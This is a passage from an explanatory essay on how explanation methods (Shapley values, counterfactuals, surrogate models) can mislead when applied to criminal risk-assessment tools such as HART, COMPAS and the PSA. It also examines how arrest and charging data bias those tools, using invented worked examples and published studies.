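| **GAM with pair terms** | **0.71** |
| Random forest | 0.70 |
| COMPAS | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 |
| Rule list | 0.69 |
| Sparse linear model | 0.68 |

The comparison is uneven because the figures for the neural network and COMPAS come from earlier papers by other researchers, and the network used 12 inputs while the GAM used seven. With 1,543 test cases, chance alone could shift any of these AUCs by about 0.02. The GAM's exact rank in the table is therefore not meaningful, but on this evidence it lost no detectable accuracy in one Florida county.

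### Shapley values

HART has interactions throughout, as random forests generally do, so no list of separate effects will add up to its forecast. The Shapley value, which comes from work in game theory on dividing a shared cost, deals with interactions by averaging. The analyst starts with a reference person and changes the inputs to the defendant's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. They repeat this for every possible order of the inputs, and each input's contribution is its average movement. In the notation of Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, lightly adapted, the contribution of input i is:

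φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The set S contains |S| inputs, and v(S) is the score of someone who has the defendant's values for those inputs and the reference person's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

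Take the person in the table above who is under 25 and has three or more earlier arrests, and use someone with neither factor as the reference. Two inputs have only two possible orders:

| Order | Youth adds | Arrests add |
|---|---|---|
| Youth first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Arrests first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.35** |

The two contributions sum to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.80. But if this person were 25 or over with the same arrests, the tool would give 0.40. That is a drop of 0.40, more than the 0.25 attributed to youth.

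Both numbers are correct. The 0.40 is how much this person's score would fall if only their age group were different. The 0.25 is youth's share when the rise of 0.60 is divided between the two inputs. Youth gets the 0.10 it adds alone plus half of the 0.30 that comes from the combination. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that a Shapley value is always an input's own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Removing either input, however, also removes the whole interaction, so the score falls by 0.40 without youth and by 0.50 without the arrests. These add up to 0.90, more than the total rise of 0.60, because both include the same 0.30.

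Confusing the two could lead to someone losing their liberty. Suppose high risk starts at 0.50, and a lawyer wants to know whether the client would still be high risk if the court disregarded the client's youth. Subtracting youth's contribution from the score gives 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, which is still high, so the lawyer might drop the point. But the tool itself would give 0.40, which is below the threshold.

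The lawyer could not tell from the contributions that the subtraction is wrong. A different tool might give 0.45 for youth alone, 0.55 for arrests alone and 0.80 for both, with no interaction. Its Shapley values for this person would also be 0.25 and 0.35, but there the subtraction would be right. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. If the defence knows that the model is additive, it can subtract safely, because the order in which the inputs are added makes no difference. Shapley values for Daniel's points, measured against someone with none, are then 3, 2 and 1, as before.

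The choice of reference matters as well, because the contributions sum to the gap between the defendant's score and the reference score. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that such data rarely offers a neutral reference person. Setting every input to zero is simple, but would compare the defendant with a newborn. Many analysts instead use a whole population and average the results over everyone in it. Suppose that half of the population has neither factor, 20 per cent are only young, 20 per cent have only the arrests, and 10 per cent have both. The average risk is then 0.32. Against that population, youth contributes 0.205 and arrests 0.275, which sum to 0.48. Youth's contribution is almost a fifth smaller than before, although the defendant and the tool have not changed.

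Sundararajan and Najmi describe other versions that give very different results, including one that can assign a contribution to an input the model never uses. A statement such as "age contributed 0.25" is therefore incomplete without the version and the reference.

Calculating these values requires a working copy of the tool that can score made-up people, but not its formula. With 34 inputs there are about 17 billion sets to consider, so programs such as SHAP, the most widely used, sample the orders in which inputs are added or use the structure of decision trees to shorten the calculation. A defendant can use the values to spot a false or objectionable input that strongly affected the score, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if the court struck that input out. They are useful in an appeal only if the file also records the reference and the version of the method.

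### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation answers the lawyer's question directly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines it as a statement that a person received one score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have received another if those inputs had been different and everything else the same. Ideally, it changes the inputs as little as possible.

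For the person with a risk of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.50, the explanation would read: "You are in the high-risk band. If you had been 25 or over, with the same arrests, your risk would have been 0.40 and you would not have been in that band." It is equally true that, at the same age but with fewer than three earlier arrests, the person's risk would have been 0.30, which is also below the threshold.

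The answer depends on the threshold, which the contributions ignore:

| High risk starts at | What would have taken this person out of the band | Contributions of youth and arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Being 25 or over, or having fewer than three arrests | 0.25 and 0.35 |
| 0.35 | Having fewer than three arrests | 0.25 and 0.35 |
| 0.25 | Both together | 0.25 and 0.35 |

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) concludes that explaining a score and explaining a decision are separate tasks. In one of its examples, three inputs contribute 6, 6 and 10 to a score of 22, and the decision goes against anyone who scores 1 or more. Removing the third input, which has the largest contribution, leaves a score of 2, so the decision stays the same. A defendant who saw only the contributions would focus on the wrong input.

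Sun and Shen's own illustration has this problem. A hypothetical 28-year-old has an estimated risk of 0.62, and nobody has verified whether he has a job. They recommend checking, because the estimate would be 0.58 if he does and 0.69 if he doesn't. But the threshold for high risk in their example is 0.55, so proof of employment would lower his score and still leave him classified as high risk.

"As little as possible" also needs a definition. Suppose the person in the table is 19 and has three arrests. They would be in a lower band if they were six years older or had one fewer arrest, but years and arrests have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies in the population (its median absolute deviation). If age typically varies by eight years and arrests by two, the changes count as 0.75 and 0.5, so the change in arrests is smaller.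 If arrests typically vary by only one, that change counts as 1, and the change in age is smaller. Because no measure is clearly right, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals rather than one.

They propose three aims for an explanation: to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation so that the next decision goes better. The third aim is realistic for a loan applicant who could earn more or borrow less, but it offers little to someone facing custody tomorrow, who can't become 25 or undo an arrest. Sun and Shen designed their counterfactuals partly as advice, so they hold age, sex and race fixed and never shorten a criminal record. Under those rules, the person in the table would get no counterfactual, and in Sun and Shen's own seven-input model, little can vary except the current charge. But if one of the three arrests belongs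 to somebody else, the defendant needs to be told "with one arrest fewer you would not be high risk". For a custody decision, the program should be able to change any fact that might be wrong in the record.

Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for the smallest changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. When the search allowed only valid values for race, the changes for the Black students in their first set of examples included being white. This proves that race affected those predictions. But race may still have affected a prediction when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a smaller change to the other inputs may have been enough.

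Anyone producing a counterfactual must be able to run the tool on altered facts and know where the bands begin or, as with Daniel, which grid the court uses. The vendor does not have to reveal the formula. This is the best method described here for finding which factual errors are worth pursuing. An appeal court could use it to decide whether an error changed the band, but it is almost no help in judging whether the weights are reasonable.

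### Summaries of the whole model

Some methods describe a tool's behaviour across a population instead of one person's result. To measure permutation importance, an analyst shuffles one input's values among the people in the data, runs the tool again and measures how much accuracy falls. If shuffling age lowers the AUC from 0.71 to 0.65 and shuffling the charge category lowers it only to 0.70, the tool relies more heavily on age. The fall in accuracy does not show whether youth raises or lowers the score. The analyst must be able to run the tool and needs data on people whose outcomes are known.

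Partial dependence, the method behind the age plots for HART, does show direction, and it doesn't require outcome data. The analyst gives everyone in the data the same age, averages the scores, and repeats this for other ages. In the invented population above, 30 per cent have three or more arrests. Setting everyone's age below 25 gives an average risk of 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.45, and setting it higher gives 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.26. Youth therefore adds 0.19 on average. But it adds 0.10 for people with fewer than three arrests and 0.40 for everyone else, so the average doesn't match the effect for anyone in the population.

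Such summaries can hide large differences between defendants. In *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2025) trained a random forest on data from 3,373 Broward County defendants to predict who would get a high COMPAS score for violence. On a standard measure of importance, based on how well the forest's questions about each input sort the training cases, earlier offences scored 203 and age 197, far ahead of anything else. The forest gave the same 84 per cent chance of a high score to a 23-year-old white man with four earlier offences and a 35-year-old Black woman with thirteen.

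Vuk and colleagues then looked at which inputs tended to appear together on the branches each person followed. The woman's result seemed to come mainly from the length of her record, and the man's from the combination of his youth and a record that was not especially long. They would need different arguments in court, and a ranking with offences and age almost level at the top would not have helped either of them find the right one.

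Summaries like these are more useful to an agency deciding whether to adopt a tool, or to an expert who disputes its use of an input, such as age in Daniel's case. They cannot reveal an error in one person's record.

### Surrogate models

All the methods so far require either the model or the ability to run it. A surrogate model requires neither if someone has released enough scores. The analyst fits a readable model that predicts the black box's scores from the inputs, then examines that model instead of the original.

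*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fits two such models to the same people and inputs. The first, called the mimic, predicts the tool's scores, and the second predicts what the people went on to do. Both are GAMs, so an analyst can compare their age curves directly. Where the mimic's curve is higher, the tool appears to treat people of that age as riskier than their recorded outcomes justify.

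Tan and colleagues first tried the method on tools whose workings they partly knew. One was a published rule for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, which gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 from 126,457 stops and gave 37 irrelevant inputs a weight of zero. The other tool was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The researchers had 16 inputs, and the police said the score used eight of them. The mimic gave the other eight, including race and sex, practically no importance.

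For COMPAS, the mimic and the outcome model gave the number of earlier offences nearly the same effect, but the mimic put African American defendants at higher risk than the outcomes warranted and white defendants at lower risk. However, COMPAS was harder to mimic. The mimic's predictions typically missed the real score by about two points on the ten-point scale, enough to turn a 6 (medium risk) into an 8 (high risk), and replacing the GAM with a random forest did not help.

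Tan and colleagues suspected that the Florida data lacked something COMPAS uses, and tested for this. If a useful input is missing, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other tools. The missing inputs may well include the questionnaire answers that Rudin and colleagues also lacked. If those answers differ on average between racial groups, the mimic will attribute part of their effect to race. The audit is therefore good evidence that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar recorded histories, but much weaker evidence about why they did.

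This kind of audit needs only inputs, scores and outcomes, so journalists and researchers can use it to look for discrimination without the vendor's help. It is of little use to a defendant with a question about one score, because the mimic model may be wrong about that person.

A surrogate can also be fitted to a single case. LIME, a popular program, makes many small changes to one person's inputs, records the resulting scores and fits a simple model to them. This requires access to the running tool. Wachter and colleagues object that such a model can be arbitrarily wrong for other inputs, and doubt that a lay person could tell where it stops being reliable.

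Analysts sometimes build a model that imitates a risk score, then calculate Shapley values from the imitation. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) describes doing this with boosted trees that imitate COMPAS. The trees had an AUC of 0.83 for telling low COMPAS scores from higher ones, so they misordered about one in six pairs of a low and a higher score. Even if the Shapley values divide the trees' output perfectly, a defendant would be wrong to present them as the contributions to a COMPAS score.

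## Testing whether the contributions are true to the model

A list of contributions can add up to exactly the right score and still mislead a defendant about how the tool works. Consider an invented tool that uses a single fact, whether a person has earlier arrests. Half the population has earlier arrests and half lives in district A, and the two go together for 80 per cent of people:

| | Lives in district A | Lives elsewhere |
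|---|---|---|
| **Earlier arrests** | 40% of people, risk 0.60 | 10% of people, risk 0.60 |
| **No earlier arrests** | 10% of people, risk 0.20 | 40% of people, risk 0.20 |

A defendant with earlier arrests lives in district A and alleges that the tool discriminates by address. Their risk is 0.60 and the population average is 0.40, so the contributions must sum to 0.20. One standard version of the Shapley value assigns all 0.20 to the arrests. Another assigns 0.14 to the arrests and 0.06 to the district, even though the tool does not use addresses.

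### Two ways of leaving an input out

Computing Shapley values requires a rule for filling in the facts that the analyst has not yet added. Under the interventional convention, the analyst draws the missing facts from the whole population, regardless of the facts already added. Under the conditional convention, the analyst draws them only from people who share the facts already added.

Here the conventions differ at one step, after the analyst has added the district but not the arrests. Half the population has arrests, so the interventional average stays at 0.40. Among residents of district A, 80 per cent have arrests, so the conditional average rises to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.52.

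| Order | Interventional: district, arrests | Conditional: district, arrests |
|---|---|---|
| District first | 0, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.08 |
| Arrests first | 0, 0.20 | 0, 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0, 0.20** | **0.06, 0.14** |

If the defendant's complaint is that the tool counts their address against them, the interventional result of 0 is the relevant one, and it is correct, because the same person at another address would still have a risk of 0.60. But the defendant may mean that people from district A get higher scores, which the interventional result doesn't measure. Their average risk is 0.52, against 0.28 elsewhere, because more of them have arrests. The conditional result of 0.06 reflects this association, but a judge could easily think it means that the tool adds 0.06 for living in district A, so it is better to report the two averages.

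Researchers disagree about which convention is right. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over "indirect influence", in which some see credit for an unused input as a useful sign of a proxy and others see it as a paradox. Each convention also has a practical drawback. The conditional one requires a second model of how the inputs relate to each other. The interventional one can require scores for people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with a conviction from 15 years ago, and nothing in the tool's training data shows how it should score them.

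*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice should depend on the application. That seems right, but someone then has to make the choice and disclose it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the standard program for tree-based models offers two settings, which give different results whenever inputs are correlated. Two experts could therefore run the same program on the same forest and give a court different contributions.

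Reporting correlated inputs as a group avoids the conflict, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) develops this approach for neural networks. Arrests and district together contribute 0.20 under both conventions. But this defendant wants to know how much of the 0.20 comes from the address, and the group total doesn't show that.

### The disagreement problem

Different explanation methods also give conflicting results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost all routinely used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They were concerned when two methods gave different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the score. They did not expect the numbers to match, because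 LIME and SHAP measure different things.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose that two methods produce these top-four lists for one defendant (the lists are invented):

| Rank | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier arrests, raises risk | Earlier arrests, raises risk |
| 2 | Age, raises risk | Age, lowers risk |
| 3 | Current charge, raises risk | Employment, lowers risk |
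| 4 | Employment, lowers risk | Sex, raises risk |

Three of the four inputs appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Two have the same rank (rank agreement 0.5), and two have the same direction (sign agreement 0.5). Only earlier arrests match on both rank and direction, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The last two measures compare the order of any inputs the user cares about. One uses the correlation between the rankings, and the other uses the share of pairs in the same order. An expert who reported only the 0.75 would hide that the methods disagree about whether age counts for or against the defendant.

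The researchers then trained models on seven facts about 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS rated each one high or low risk. They applied six explanation methods to a neural network, which gave 15 pairs of methods to compare. In ten of the pairs, the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed more about which inputs belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five from seven inputs must share at least three. The methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about a logistic regression. These models only imitated COMPAS, so the results are evidence about the explanation methods rather than about COMPAS itself.

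In a further study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners said which of two conflicting explanations from the neural network they would rely on. When they saw a conflict and SHAP was one of the options, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better fitted their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their everyday work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

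Choosing between explanations by intuition is especially risky in a custody case. An explanation is most valuable when it shows that the tool does something nobody expected, such as giving heavy weight to an address, but a reader who trusts only plausible explanations will reject it.

Explanation methods still disagree. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the input ranked first by LIME was ranked eleventh by SHAP. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements to interactions and correlated inputs, and proposes dividing the population into regions where the methods agree. With the invented tool described earlier, which combined youth and arrests, an analyst could explain the scores of people with three or more arrests separately. Youth always adds 0.40 in that group, so no interaction is left for the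 methods to divide differently. This seems more promising than the proposal in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) to train models so that explanation methods agree about them, because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Different tools with identical contributions

The next invented tool does use the address. The population is the same as before, but the risks are different:

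| | Lives in district A | Lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier arrests** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **No earlier arrests** | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The defendant's risk is again 0.60, but at another address it would be 0.50. If high risk started at 0.55, the address would determine whether the defendant was in the high-risk band. Yet the contributions are the same as for the tool that ignores addresses: 0 and 0.20 under the interventional convention, and 0.06 and 0.14 under the conditional one.

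The district's contribution is 0 because its effects cancel out. Living in district A raises the predicted risk for people with arrests and lowers it for people without. Under the interventional convention, adding the district first moves the average predicted risk from 0.40 to 0.35, and adding it last moves it from 0.55 to 0.60. These changes of −0.05 and +0.05 average to 0. An unused input always gets 0 under this convention, but an input that gets 0 may still matter a great deal to the person in front of the court.

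Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions sum to the gap between the person's score and the average. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect.

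The theorem concerns someone who uses a contribution to work out how the model behaves near a particular person, for example whether a change in an input would affect the score. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none, each taken for the least favourable model. If the possible models are flexible enough, any rule for interpreting the contribution satisfies:

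specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Therefore, if a rule is guaranteed to catch at least 70 per cent of real effects, it cannot also be guaranteed to clear more than 30 per cent of the inputs that have no effect. A person could match those guarantees by ignoring the explanation and declaring an effect at random 70 per cent of the time.

The proof works by changing the model for inputs far from the defendant's. Suppose the score, plotted as a curve against one input, rises near the defendant's value. The contribution also depends on the average score in the reference population, which includes people on distant parts of the curve. Bending those parts changes the average, and so can give the contribution any value. The same is possible for a curve that falls near the defendant's value. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a small change in the defendant's facts but give identical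 contributions.

Linear models avoid the problem because their slope is the same everywhere. A published age curve also avoids it, since a lawyer can see whether the curve rises or falls at the client's age. The theorem is meant for neural networks and does not strictly cover random forests, because their output changes in steps.

The result also describes the worst case, which a model trained on real data might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks trained on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test, while simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained did much better on some of the tabular datasets. None of the data concerned criminal justice, so the size of the problem for a tool like HART is unknown.

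They propose running the model repeatedly with altered inputs. For a model with ten inputs and an output that cannot change too abruptly, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of the effects they were looking for, without false alarms. A computer can do that many runs quickly for most risk tools. For the defendant in district A, a single run with a different address would distinguish the two invented tools.

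### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (ranking every input without ties) all at once. If arrests and district carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on arrests and another a model that relies mainly on district. A faithful ranking must then change between runs, while a stable one will be wrong about one of the models unless it ties the two inputs, which makes it incomplete.

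They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, and concluded that using SHAP to look for proxy discrimination is unreliable when inputs are correlated. (They also wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues showed completeness and linearity cannot coexist; SHAP has both.) The imbalance between correlated inputs should be less severe in random forests than in boosted trees. Their fix is to train 25 or more models and average the contributions, reporting ties where the inputs are interchangeable. This would help an agency decide whether to keep an input in the tool. It is less useful to a defendant, because the defendant's score came from one of those models, not the average.

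Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how many possible models an explanation rules out. They call an explanation informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less complex than the original set. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the model is, or supply an explanation and certify that it holds for a whole neighbourhood of similar people.

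This standard is stricter than some defendants need. If correcting a date of birth would move one person from high to medium risk, knowing that could settle the person's dispute, even though it explains almost nothing about the rest of a large model. The result is a more serious problem for an agency that presents a list of contributions as an account of how its tool produces scores.

### Surrogates that are right nine times in ten

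*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a simpler objection to surrogate models. A surrogate that always matched the black box could replace it, so a surrogate that is needed only as an explanation must sometimes be wrong. If a surrogate agreed with the tool for 90 per cent of people, about 1,220 of the 12,200 people whom Durham assessed would have had an explanation of a result they did not receive. Nobody assessed could have known whether they were among the 1,220 without checking the tool itself.

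Even for the other 90 per cent, the surrogate may get the right answer from the wrong inputs. In the first district example, with high risk starting at 0.50, a surrogate that used only addresses and marked everyone in district A as high risk would match the tool for 80 per cent of people, even though the tool's only input is not address. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that marks people as high risk because they are black, when the tool uses age and criminal history.

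Rudin would prefer to call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The new name would help in court, because a trend plainly describes many people. The objection is weaker against a counterfactual produced by running the real tool, because that is a true, if narrow, statement about the tool.

### What a reviewer can ask for

A developer can also make explanations hide a model's use of a protected trait such as race, and Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that explanations added after training cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. A reviewer should therefore choose the test cases rather than accept the vendor's. Four checks cover the failures described above:

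| Check | What to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stated baseline | The reference person or population, the convention for missing inputs, and the software version | "Age contributed 0.12", with no comparison given |
| Fidelity on similar cases | The tool's results for people like the defendant, beside what the explanation predicts for them | Only an average for the whole population |
| Agreement across methods | Results from at least two methods, including direction and order | Only a count of shared inputs |
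| Stability under small changes | Repeat runs, and runs with slightly altered inputs | Contributions that move when the score does not |

The first check takes almost no effort. Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the baseline as a failure only when the analyst does not state the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, propose testing fidelity by counting how often the explanation and the model disagree about similar people. If an explanation implies that everyone in a group of 200 is high risk, but the model puts 14 of them in a lower band, the loss (the rate of disagreement) is 7 per cent. The group must be reasonably large, because an explanation that applies only to the defendant will have no errors and reveal nothing beyond the score.

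Shapley values do not come with a group of this kind, but a reviewer can compare the change in score they seem to predict with the actual change. In the earlier example of youth and arrests, youth contributed 0.25 but removing it lowered the score by 0.40, a difference of 0.15. A reviewer should also ask for the results by race and sex. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that fidelity was up to 21 per cent lower for disadvantaged groups than on average, and that rebalancing the data used to build the explanations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

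Outsiders who have only scores and explanations will often find too few similar people to check. If similar people must match on ten independent yes-or-no inputs, each of which splits the population in half, only one person in 1,024 matches. That would be about 12 of the people Durham assessed, and with 20 inputs there would probably be none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need greater access to a complex model to audit it usefully.

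Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than disagreement. The two district tools produced matching contributions under both conventions, even though only one used the address. When methods conflict, a reviewer should first check that they used the same baseline and convention, then change the disputed input and rerun the tool.

Stability matters most when a report quotes exact numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a fixed model with age given as a number or sorted into bands. In the worst case, 94 per cent of people had a large change in their SHAP contributions while their predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, so "age was among the main factors" would have been a safer statement than a figure to two decimal places. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than changing the format of age did.

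However, a sudden change in an explanation is not always a fault. On Daniel's 23rd birthday, the contribution of age to his PSA new-arrest points would fall from 2 to 0, because the tool adds those points only for people under 23. A reviewer should be suspicious only when the contribution jumps without a matching change in how the tool treats the person.

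## Asking what the training data and the predicted outcome stand for

Three of Daniel's six new-arrest points on the PSA come from his pending charge. Nobody can dispute that contribution, because the tool adds points, but explaining why a pending charge should be worth three points is much harder. Presumably people with pending charges were arrested again more often in the developers' 750,000 cases. They may have committed more offences, or police may have been quicker to arrest people they already knew. The points would be the same either way, so to tell the difference, a reviewer has to examine the records behind the tool and ask what the predicted outcome measures.

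### Two areas with the same amount of crime

Suppose the north and south of a town each have 1,000 residents. In each half, 400 people offended in the past two years, and the same 400 will offend again in the next two. (Real offending is less regular, but this keeps the arithmetic short.) In each period, police catch half the offenders in the north and a quarter of those in the south, and they never arrest an innocent person. A developer fits a tool to the arrest records, using only where a person lives and whether they have an earlier arrest.

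| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier arrest** | 100 of 200 have a new arrest, risk 0.50 | 25 of 100, risk 0.25 |
| **No earlier arrest** | 100 of 800, risk 0.13 | 75 of 900, risk 0.08 |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, since the risk in every box matches the arrest rate. For a northerner with an earlier arrest, the risk is 0.50 against an average of 0.15. Of that 0.35 difference, the interventional Shapley values attribute 0.27 to the earlier arrest and 0.08 to the address. A judge would probably find that reasonable, because the person's own record matters most and the north does have more arrests. Both contributions are true to the model, but neither shows that the whole difference between north and south comes from policing.

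The tool also ranks some people in the wrong order. Among residents with no earlier arrest, it gives northerners the higher score, although 25 per cent of them will offend again (200 of 800), compared with 33 per cent of southerners (300 of 900). The southern rate is higher because southern police missed more offenders the first time.

Dropping the address only partly removes the gap between north and south. With earlier arrests as the only input, the risk score is 0.42 for people with an earlier arrest and 0.10 for everyone else. The average score is still 0.17 in the north and 0.13 in the south, because twice as many northerners have an arrest on record.

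The gap can also widen over time. If the police mistake arrest figures for crime figures and move patrols north, they might catch 60 per cent of northern offenders and 15 per cent of southern ones. They would then record 240 arrests in the north and 60 in the south, and the ratio would rise from two to one to four to one with no change in offending. HART's developers acknowledged this risk when they used postcodes. This worsens a tool's weights only if someone refits it to the new records, but even with fixed weights, more northerners would have a previous arrest that adds points to their score.

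### Which offences lead to an arrest

Real arrest rates do vary this much, though not always in the direction critics of risk tools expect. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of the incidents with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62 and 44 per cent) and robbery (36 and 19 per cent), and small for murder (73 and 67 per cent) and rape (27 and 25 per cent).

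Much of the difference came from geography. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. They tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race with a regression, but the estimate changed in size and even direction depending on which incidents they included, so they drew no causal conclusion.

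A tool fitted to arrests for violence in Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis. It would also tend to underestimate the risk from people who commit rape, because few rapes lead to an arrest. Police often find drug and traffic offences by looking for them, and the researchers cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these offences. An outcome such as "any new arrest" combines all these types of offence. Without a breakdown by offence, nobody can say whether a given defendant's score is too high or too low.

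These figures cannot be used to calculate a correction factor either. They cover only incidents known to the police, and victims in a 2019 national survey said they had reported about two in five violent victimisations to the police. The database also cannot be used to track an offender across incidents.

Some developers predict reconviction instead of rearrest. This excludes arrests that had no real case behind them, but it misses every offence that never led to an arrest, and charging decisions and plea bargains also affect who is convicted. Several studies have found that people in pretrial detention plead guilty to charges that would not have led to a conviction if they had been free, so a custody decision can cause a conviction that a risk tool later counts.

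### Charges that do not last

When police in San Francisco take someone to jail, the officer chooses the booking charges with almost no oversight. The district attorney has about 48 hours to decide which charges to file. The PSA report is due within 24 hours, so it relies on the officer's charges.

Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, measured how much this matters, using 1,916 records from the city's 2016–17 pilot of the PSA. They wrote code that reproduced the tool's final recommendation in 97.4 per cent of cases, then ran it again with only the charges that ended in a conviction. In 27.4 per cent of the cases that had finished by then, the booking charges produced a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges did.

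| Share of cases with | Booking charges | Conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic "release not recommended" | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Recommendation raised one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

The booking charge affects the recommendation mostly outside the PSA's points. Within the PSA, it affects only the violence flag, but San Francisco's own rules also used certain charges to raise the recommendation or rule out release. A complete and accurate list of what contributed to a defendant's new-arrest and failure-to-appear scores could therefore omit the charge that decided the recommendation.

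Charges that did not hold up led to an automatic exclusion in 24.5 per cent of Black defendants' cases and 18.1 per cent of other defendants' cases. These charges made the final recommendation stricter about equally often for the two groups (27.2 and 27.5 per cent), but only because more Black defendants were already at or near the top level. Lum and colleagues warn that the racial gap might reappear in the recommendations of a county with a more lenient grid.

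A conviction is an imperfect test of whether a charge was fair. Some people whose charges fail did commit the offence. The researchers also counted no conviction when a defendant pleaded guilty only in another case as part of a joint deal, which may exaggerate the effect. Pressure to plead guilty can make it look smaller. The sample came from one city's public defender's office, where Boudin worked. Even so, the basic finding is hard to dismiss, because the same code produced both sets of recommendations and only the charges differed.

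The study did not test pending charges from earlier arrests, but they raise a similar problem. If prosecutors drop Daniel's pending charge next month, his three points will have come from an accusation that never led to a conviction. His record contains no error to correct, because the charge was pending when he was scored. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the PSA printout lists the events behind each input, so his lawyer can find the case and tell the judge if it looks weak.

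### People whose outcomes nobody saw

If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their co-authors with formalising this as the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe.

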